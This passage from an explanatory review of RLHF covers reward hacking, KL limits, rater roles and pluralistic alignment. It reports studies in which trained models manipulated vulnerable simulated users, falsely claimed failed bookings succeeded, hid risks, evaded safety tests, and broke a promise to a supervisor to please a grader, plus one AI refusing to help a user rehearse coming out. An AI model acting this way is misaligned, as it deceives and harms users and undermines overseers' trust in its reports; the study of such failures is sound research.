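The critique has limits too. It covers only one of the three combinations of task and reward, and it didn't repeat the human study. It tested for reward hacking by checking whether accuracy falls as reward rises, whereas Wen and colleagues mainly measured how often people accept wrong answers. A model that is right 72% of the time might still argue very persuasively for its wrong answers. If people accepted 70% of those errors, as in the original study, accepted errors would make up about 20% of all answers,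 compared with about 24% before training. People would accept wrong answers slightly less often overall, but each remaining error would be harder to catch.

Nobody has rerun the programming experiment. Its code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code that people struggle to read. The evaluators could run the programs, so their errors are harder to blame on missing information. But there were only ten evaluators, the increase in their errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the reward came from two easy tests rather than human preference data.

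### Simulated users who reward harm

The paid raters in these studies tried to judge correctly, but users have other reasons for giving a thumbs up, and some users reward answers that harm them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a safety-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters on ratings from other language models playing users. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which learns from single good or bad ratings instead of pairs, and repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and training several times.

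| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talk resembling therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful | The user tries it and enjoys it | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Endorse even extreme views |

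The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users prefer sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate answers.

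A group this small can have such an effect because training adjusts the answers to each prompt separately. Suppose sound advice pleases 70% of ordinary users and 10% of the vulnerable 2%, while encouragement pleases 5% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones. If the model couldn't tell the two groups apart, training would favour sound advice for everyone, because it would please 69% of users overall and encouragement would please 7%. But when a prompt reveals that the user is vulnerable, encouragement scores higher, no matter how small the vulnerable group is.

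Manipulation is less of a worry with paid raters, mainly because a model usually has no information about the rater who will score its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most raters share. Williams and colleagues note an exception for raters who hold the conversation themselves, as Anthropic's early workers did, because their messages reveal something about them. An assistant with a memory of its user has far more information to use.

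### Safety measures that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. The harmful behaviour declined little, even when these data made up to 75% of the total. But the models scored better on standard safety tests, which made them look safer than they were.

They next had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had gone through, but the model instead learned to nudge users away from booking at all, which is harder to notice. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned from the borderline ones that remained.

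Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores matched the original model's, since a general test rarely includes the kind of user who triggers the behaviour. Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable way to detect the behaviour either, because when the researchers let it reason before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful answer as being for the user's own good.

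The users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such answers or how clearly their messages would identify them. The researchers told the simulators how to react, and they concede that the advice setting, in which users who try something harmful have a good experience, is unrealistic. A language model also wrote the users' descriptions, which may contain plainer clues than real conversations do, although the trained model still targeted users when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible. The simulation shows that an ordinary training method will lead a model to exploit a weakness in the feedback if there is one, and that common safeguards can miss the result. The flattering GPT-4o update suggests that real user feedback has such weaknesses, as Chandna and colleagues accept, but it doesn't show that a deployed model has singled out vulnerable people.

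### Siding with the grader

Each of these behaviours exploits a particular weakness. A model could also learn a more general tendency to do whatever it predicts its grader will reward, even when its users or developer want something else. This tendency is hard to measure because, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model with it behaves like one without it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages. For one copy, these documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and a developer that prefers the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The measure is

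gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy uses it).

A positive gap means that behaviour follows the grader. The researchers gave the two authorities conflicting preferences because, in earlier trials, a model told only about the grader's preferences tended to assume that everyone shared them. As a check, they trained three models, one to please a user, one to please a grader and one to please a developer. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom the model was trained to please in every case.

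The main test used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more, including in tests of honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so most of the difference came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

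*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, reports the same pattern in a task about falsifying regulatory reports. It also describes a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. That model's average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow its grader, but only indirect evidence about human raters. The grader in the documents was an automatic code scorer, the tests mostly involved programming, and the o3 versions were not the released product. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. If a chat model did learn this tendency, raters couldn't detect it by approving or rejecting answers, because the model would be honest wherever it expected them to reward honesty.

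A model can also affect its own preference data without having any beliefs about a grader, because raters choose among the model's own answers. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that if a bias tends to appear in the better answers, it can enter the data and grow during training even if no rater likes it.

### Does a tighter KL limit protect raters?

The penalty for moving away from the reference model is the usual defence against reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a model moves further away. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true judge and trained smaller ones on its verdicts. They then optimised language models against the small reward models and had the large one score the results. With d as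 the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as constants fitted to the data, the true score followed

d·(a − b·d) for best-of-N selection, and d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Both curves rise, peak and then fall, as Stiennon and colleagues had seen with human raters. The first peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

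Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty didn't improve the true score at any given divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping it by hand, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the true score. In those experiments, penalising length didn't stop the decline in the true score and may have made it worse.

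A tighter limit can still stop a model before the peak, and how tight it should be depends on the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified setting, the gain in true reward can't exceed

s·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt and s is the standard deviation of the true reward. With 100,000 comparisons and p at 1%, the logarithm is 7.6. A limit well above that only gives the model room to exploit errors, and doubling the data raises the figure by just 0.7. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge, a law of this form explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

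Both studies define the large reward model's scores as correct, and their comparisons contain at most random noise, not mistakes that most people share. Neither study therefore covers raters who can be fooled.

### When even a tight limit fails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a model can sometimes get enormous rewards while barely differing from the reference model. They treat each score as the true value plus an error, and the outcome depends on how rare extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

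Suppose the model changes just enough to give answers scoring above t with probability 10/t. Those answers alone contribute at least 10 to the average score. The table shows the KL divergence this requires.

| Threshold t | Heavy tail, chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ | Light tail, chance is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the model can gain 10 points on average, with almost no divergence, by very occasionally giving an answer with a huge score. If that score is nearly all error, the model is no more useful than before, and no limit on divergence above zero rules this out. With light tails and errors that are independent of true value, true value provably keeps growing as the penalty weakens, provided true value has no upper limit.

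Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, whose scores looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with exceptional scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 at a divergence of about 13, a very small gain for that much divergence. So this kind of failure looks unlikely with reward models like these. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as a thumbs up, can't cause it.

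The other condition, that errors are independent of true value, is harder to meet. Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value are related. In their example, errors average zero but occur only among mediocre answers. Selecting the highest scores then favors mediocre answers whose errors raised their scores and misses excellent ones. Fooled raters violate independence in a more damaging way, because they overrate wrong answers.

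A model can also seriously harm a few people while its average divergence stays small. If it gives 2% of its users an answer that the reference model would give once in a million times, and answers everyone else as before, the average KL divergence is 0.02 × log(1,000,000), or about 0.28. Giving every user the best of three sampled answers would produce a larger divergence, about 0.43. At β = 0.1, the ideal solution makes the rare answer as likely as all the others combined once those users prefer it to the others in 80% of comparisons.

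A stronger penalty would prevent this, as β = 1 kept the wrong answer below 9% in the first example. But it would suppress a rare *correct* answer just as much, because the formula has no term for correctness.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that some recent models are trained without the KL penalty when a fixed rule checks the answer, partly because the penalty slows training. They propose penalising steepness instead, arguing that a reward model's mistakes often form narrow peaks, where a small change to an answer changes its score a lot, and that training can avoid these peaks without staying close to the reference model. The method beat a KL penalty in tests with reward models, fixed rules and AI judges. But they don't show that it avoids errors spread over a wide region,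 as a general tendency to score confident prose too highly would be.

A method that uses only the ratings cannot detect when those ratings are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for automatic checkers that accept some wrong answers. The complete training record, including every answer, verdict and probability, would be the same if those answers were right. A monitor that uses only this record therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, and no correction based on it, including a divergence penalty, can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also losing correct ones.

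Moya and colleagues got around the limit by auditing some of the accepted answers to see whether they were correct. Using the results to adjust training reduced accepted errors and raised correctness in several experiments, one of them with a language model. The researchers didn't study human raters, but the same reasoning applies. If raters always miss an error, more ratings from them under the same time limit can't expose it. Someone has to check a sample of the answers with more information or time, for example by reading the full passage or testing the program for longer. In the booking example, a rater who could see the tool's error message would catch the lie.

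## Whose judgement should count when people disagree?

Careful and well-informed people disagree about whether a joke about a religion is offensive, or whether a grieving person should hear about God. Raters can't settle these questions with enough time and information, as they can settle whether a booking went through. Training on a single reward will make some of these people's views rare in the model's answers.

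Whether it is harmful for a model to leave out a minority's view depends on the view. If a fifth of raters wrongly believe children can take an adult dose of a medicine, a model that never repeats this serves even those raters better. If a fifth of users want religious comfort, a model that never offers it gives them worse help. When a widely used model answers a contested political question from one side only, it may affect even people who never use it, by shifting what their fellow citizens consider open to debate. Leaving out a hateful view protects the people it is about, though it disappoints those who hold it. Ratings alone don't distinguish these cases, because a misinformed fifth and a religious fifth can produce the same numbers.

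### What are raters for?

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers should first decide what a rater's judgement is for. Raters can extend the developer's own judgement to cases its staff have no time to consider. They can give evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can hold authority, so that their decision counts because they represent the public, whether or not the developer agrees. Each role calls for different raters, questions and ways of combining the answers:

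| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgement | People who judge as the developer would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Majority vote, with dissent treated as error |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Usually a majority vote |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Keep the percentages |
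| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the assistant be able to give this answer? | A fair rule, which needs its own justification |

Coyne treats the dose of a medicine as a matter of evidence, because the right dose doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The developer should recruit people such as pharmacists and go with the majority. If 11 pharmacists are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 99% of the time. If 11 other people are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time, and adding more people like them lowers that figure. If raters were extending the company's judgement, they would check whether the answer followed its policy on medical advice, and if they had authority, members of the public would be voting on pharmacology.

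What people think of a joke is the relevant evidence of whether it is offensive. A majority vote would record a joke that offends 30% of people as inoffensive, so the developer should keep the percentage. But the percentage can mislead when the joke is about a small group. If the group makes up 2% of the population, a sample of 1,000 people will include about 20 of its members. If all 20 object and nobody else does, the recorded figure will be 2%. Coyne allows for giving such groups extra weight. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest choosing raters whom the harm would affect most directly, partly because they tend to know more about it.

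The question raters answer about a joke depends on their role. Raters who stand in for the company would apply its rules on humour, while raters with authority of their own would decide whether the assistant may tell the joke. People who find a joke offensive may still think an assistant should tell it on request.

Coyne favours giving a randomly chosen, representative group authority over contested political questions, like a small legislature. The group might decide whether an assistant should give an opinion on abortion, and the developer would accept the result. Such a body would usually start with majority rule, but losers have less reason to comply if they can't expect to win other votes, as when a small religious minority loses on every prompt.

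Coyne's example is whether an assistant should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The example is awkward because the winner is a matter of record. Representatives could reasonably decide how an assistant handles political opinions, but if they voted for refusal here, the assistant would withhold a fact from everyone who asked.

In practice, developers mix the roles. OpenAI researchers screened contractors for agreement with themselves, and wrote that they were aligning the model to the researchers' preferences. But they also tested how well candidates recognised speech that was sensitive for different groups, a skill that qualifies people to give evidence. Anthropic left the meaning of "harmful" largely to its workers, but its researchers also discussed hard cases with them on Slack, which reintroduced the researchers' views.

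A rater told only to pick the harmless answer doesn't know whether to apply company policy, their own view or their community's. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why raters so often disagree. Mixing these roles can also obscure who is responsible. A company might screen raters for agreement with its staff and then present the results as the public's judgement. It would then seem to share the blame for harmful answers while keeping control over them.

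Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements of accuracy, offensiveness, style and so on, each with suitable raters and rules. Somebody must still decide how to weigh the judgements when they conflict, and Coyne accepts that this raises the question of roles again.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Once a developer has chosen its raters, it must decide how the model should handle their disagreements. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims. Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. A model with *Overton pluralism* sets out the range of reasonable answers. (The Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A model with *steerable pluralism* answers as a Buddhist or a utilitarian would, if asked. A model with *distributional pluralism* says yes as often as people in a chosen population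 do.

Overton pluralism depends on the meaning of "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. They also let the developer exclude answers, for example on safety grounds.

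One weakness of this definition is its appeal to popularity, because a widespread medical myth could count as reasonable. Giving the myth as much space as the truth would create a false balance, a danger Sorensen and colleagues recognise. They suggest the model could state how much support or certainty each answer has.

Steerability, which lets users choose the perspective a model answers from, works well for matters of faith and taste, but someone has to decide which perspectives to offer. A model that answers as a member of a group may also stereotype that group.

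Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, but it can be a bad rule for answering questions. Like preference matching, it reproduces people's mistakes along with their opinions. If one person in twenty holds a hateful view of an ethnic group, the model would express it to one in twenty of the people who asked, including members of that group. Sorensen and colleagues also see this problem and suggest that matching might apply only within the range of reasonable answers.

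In the same study, most tuned models matched people's survey answers less well than their base versions did. For Google's Gemma, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after tuning, where 0 is a perfect match. This is a fault only if the models should have matched people's answers to those questions.

The developer must also choose which people a model should represent. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates this choice from the choice of aim, and lists whole populations, countries or regions, and subgroups as options. A model can match Americans as a whole and still misrepresent American Muslims.

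### The case for majorities and for developers

A model that always gives the majority's preferred answer often satisfies more people than one that gives each answer as often as people prefer it. Suppose 80% of users prefer coffee, 20% prefer tea, and the model knows nothing about the person asking. If it recommends coffee 80% of the time and tea 20% of the time, users get their favourite in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. If it always recommends coffee, they get it in 80%. But a model that mentions both drinks, or asks which one the user prefers, can do better than either approach.

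A more general argument for adding up preferences comes from a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out. Suppose that every person, and the AI system, follows the standard axioms for rational choice under uncertainty, and that they all share the same beliefs. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one outcome to another, the system does too. Then its utility for an outcome x must be a weighted sum of theirs:

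U(x) = w₁·U₁(x) + w₂·U₂(x) + … + wₙ·Uₙ(x).

Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining someone who has to choose without knowing which of these people they will be. Such a person should treat each possibility as equally likely.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people's preferences often don't meet the axioms, since some options are too different to rank. They add that comparing utilities between people needs a moral justification, which the theorem doesn't supply. The theorem also can't justify ordinary RLHF, which ranks answers by Borda count, not total utility.

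People who accept comparable utilities may still disagree about how to combine them. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules that give each answer the value

[average of u^(1−γ)]^(1/(1−γ)),

where u is each person's utility and γ, as written here, sets how strongly the rule dislikes inequality. When γ is 0, this is the ordinary average. When γ is 1, the rule uses the geometric mean, and as γ grows, the result approaches the utility of the worst-off person. The table applies it to the earlier example of two equal groups, who value coffee at 6 and 3, tea at 1 and 9, and water at 4 and 4.

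| γ | Coffee | Tea | Water | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 5 | 4 | Tea |
| 1 | 4.2 | 3 | 4 | Coffee |
| Very large | 3 | 1 | 4 | Water |

Each drink wins under one of the rules, and no number of extra ratings would show which rule is right.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that people often describe alignment with average preferences as democratic, although it smooths over legitimate differences. Democracies also usually protect some rights from the majority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of raters who mostly fail to notice antisemitic tropes. Averaging their ratings would train the model to miss the tropes too.

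Alternatively, the developer can set the policy itself. Coyne argues that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people, especially in matters of style. Coyne also argues that a company that makes the rules remains clearly responsible for the results, whereas one that defers to raters can partly blame them. But Coyne warns of elitism and paternalism when a few designers decide for everyone.

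People who dislike one company's policy can try another's model, but that helps less when different companies' models give similar answers. The case for letting the developer decide is therefore much stronger for an assistant's tone than for its treatment of abortion.

### Are preferences the wrong target?

All these proposals aim to satisfy people's preferences, and differ only in how they combine them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is a mistake. They argue that preferences come from people's values and reasons, and are evidence of those values. Preferences change as people learn, and they adapt to what is available, so someone in oppressive conditions may stop wanting what they can't have. Some preferences are also morally unacceptable, however sincerely people hold them.

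An assistant can also change what its users want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a definition of alignment as only satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes their desires to suit itself. In the flattery experiments, people preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise, so a system trained to satisfy that preference would have counted as a success by that definition.

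Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that many ratings aren't personal preferences. A rater who decides which answer is more truthful is applying a standard, not saying what they would enjoy. The difference affects how to combine ratings. If most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, that is good evidence that they would, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the model should write them, and there may be a case for giving copyright holders a veto.

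Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. They say a good assistant admits uncertainty about what its user wants and doesn't present hard choices as having one best answer. It leaves room for the user's values to change without manipulating the user, and refuses to help the user harm others. Raters would still help teach the model what these standards mean in practice. For limited tasks where people readily weigh one consideration against another, such as planning a trip, they accept that a learned reward can work well.

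A defender of preferences can object that if people can't agree whether an answer about abortion is good, they may not agree on the standard for judging it either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people will probably find it much easier to agree on principles than on one scale for ranking all outcomes. Where an AI system barely affects anyone except its user, people can use different systems and needn't agree. Where it could seriously harm others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that the parties will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. A developer could also use the standards that people *would* agree to, but would have to guess what those are.

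*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that even a fair negotiation may endorse bad values if the parties hold them. The paper proposes minimum requirements that no system may violate, with room for differences beyond them, and accepts that this would rule out a vast range of actual human preferences. Such requirements would protect a persecuted minority better than a vote would, but someone would have to decide what they are.

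*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) also favours principles that people agree on in advance over learning from observed behaviour. One of its examples is consistency, which prevents circular preferences. If a person prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, the system can infer that they prefer coffee to water without asking. People can easily accept this principle because it doesn't favour any drink, but they would find it much harder to agree on principles that decide between opposing moral views.

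### What people say they want

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* classifies how PRISM's 1,500 participants said an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common value, at 49%, followed by friendliness and care at 23%.

Among participants who explained what they meant by truth, some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, some wanted all sides of an issue, and some wanted facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect. Two raters who both value truth could therefore pick opposite answers about a disputed subject.

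Other requests conflicted directly. Of the 15% who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Of the 11% who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. One participant described an AI refusing to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Many people also wanted a behaviour by default but not when the user requests otherwise, a condition that a choice between two answers can't record.

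A user setting could resolve much of the disagreement about human-like behaviour, because one user's choice hardly affects other people. Safety restrictions are harder to leave to users, since someone who turns them off might use the answers to hurt others.

These figures show what came to mind, and participants may have left out things they took for granted. Two people who independently classified a tenth of the responses agreed only moderately (0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Only 38 participants, or 2.5% of the sample, objected to safety restrictions, so the split among those who mentioned the subject is weak evidence of how divided people are overall.

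People's choices can also differ from what they ask for. The researchers checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the participant had picked the option with the most errors. The researchers conclude that current methods fail to identify what people want, because models still make factual errors. But a developer may know that people want the truth and still struggle to train a model to tell it.

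### Written rules and AI judges

Written rules have an advantage over ratings because people can read the rules and object to them. In Constitutional AI, a language model applies the rules, so no rater has to guess what "harmless" means. But people still choose the rules. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* notes that the list Anthropic published in 2023 drew on the UN's declaration of human rights and on AI research labs, and that it handled cultural differences partly by telling the model to consider how a non-Western audience might react.

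The AI judge then has to interpret the rules. Coyne points out that how the judge interprets a word like "offensive" comes from its pretraining text, which mixes moral arguments with the habits of particular communities. Two judges could apply the same rule differently, just as the reward models inherited different values from Llama and Gemma.

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose changes, dozens have contributed text, and staff from research, product, safety, legal and other teams approve the final version. The goals include empowering users and preventing serious harm, but also maintaining OpenAI's "license to operate". In Coyne's terms, these rules extend the developer's judgement, although the company also considers public feedback.

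OpenAI's Model Spec separates hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, from defaults, which users and the businesses that build on its models can change. Users can generally get the assistant to insult them as a joke, despite a default against abuse, but no user can get help making a bomb. This is steerable pluralism within limits that the company sets. It works only for people who know what to ask for, because everyone else gets the defaults.

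OpenAI argues that more intelligent models will still need detailed rules, because intelligence doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. If a model were told only to be helpful and safe, it would make those trade-offs itself, and people would have nothing specific to debate. This is a good argument for publishing detailed rules, but it doesn't show that a company's employees should make the final decisions about them.

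### Asking the public

Developers have begun to consult people outside their companies. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project that involved Anthropic researchers, members of the public helped choose the principles that the AI judge applies. Coyne sees this as closer to authority, because the judge then extends the public's judgement rather than the designers'. But according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, the project included only Americans.

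In February 2025, OpenAI reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, fully describes a consultation of about the same size. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English. They each saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

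That figure is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI chose the prompts, and participants never read the Spec. The model that applied the Spec had also learned from human preference data, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the rules, as OpenAI acknowledges. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, subjects where public input matters most.

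OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A model looked for patterns and tested whether new wording would increase agreement, and a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher, unlike the automated method, noticed that participants would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some changes for the next version of the Spec, deferred others, and declined others on principle or because they weren't feasible. Proposals that affected the highest-level rules were less likely to be adopted. The reviewers also considered risks that participants had not had to weigh, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. Such risks are a fair reason not to adopt a raw vote, but OpenAI could also have explained them to participants and asked them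 again. It also didn't check the final proposals with participants, and it lists legitimacy among the limitations of the exercise.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 criteria that participants in this study had written or rated for 986 prompts. They also made a condensed version with up to four compatible criteria for each prompt. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version includes a criterion that the response should give relevant Islamic context and another that it should avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The condensed version omits both but keeps a criterion about gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the condensed version often reflects "the biases of dominant perspectives".

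They then tested both versions on new answers with 982 people. With both versions, the higher-scoring answer won a little over 60% of comparisons, so condensing the criteria barely affected the predictions. But this test measures how well the scores predict typical choices. Dropping a criterion that matters only to a few people would hardly change the result, so the test can't show that the condensed version treats those people well.

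Consulting more people would improve the evidence without giving them authority. The five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues is a far better measure of public opinion than a sample of 1,000 English readers, but it was a research study that didn't decide any model's rules. In a 2026 report on training models to show beneficial traits, OpenAI wrote that choosing values for AI systems requires "societal deliberation and collective input", but it kept the decision for itself in the 2025 consultation. Participants would have authority in Coyne's sense only if the company committed in advance to following their decision on at least some questions.
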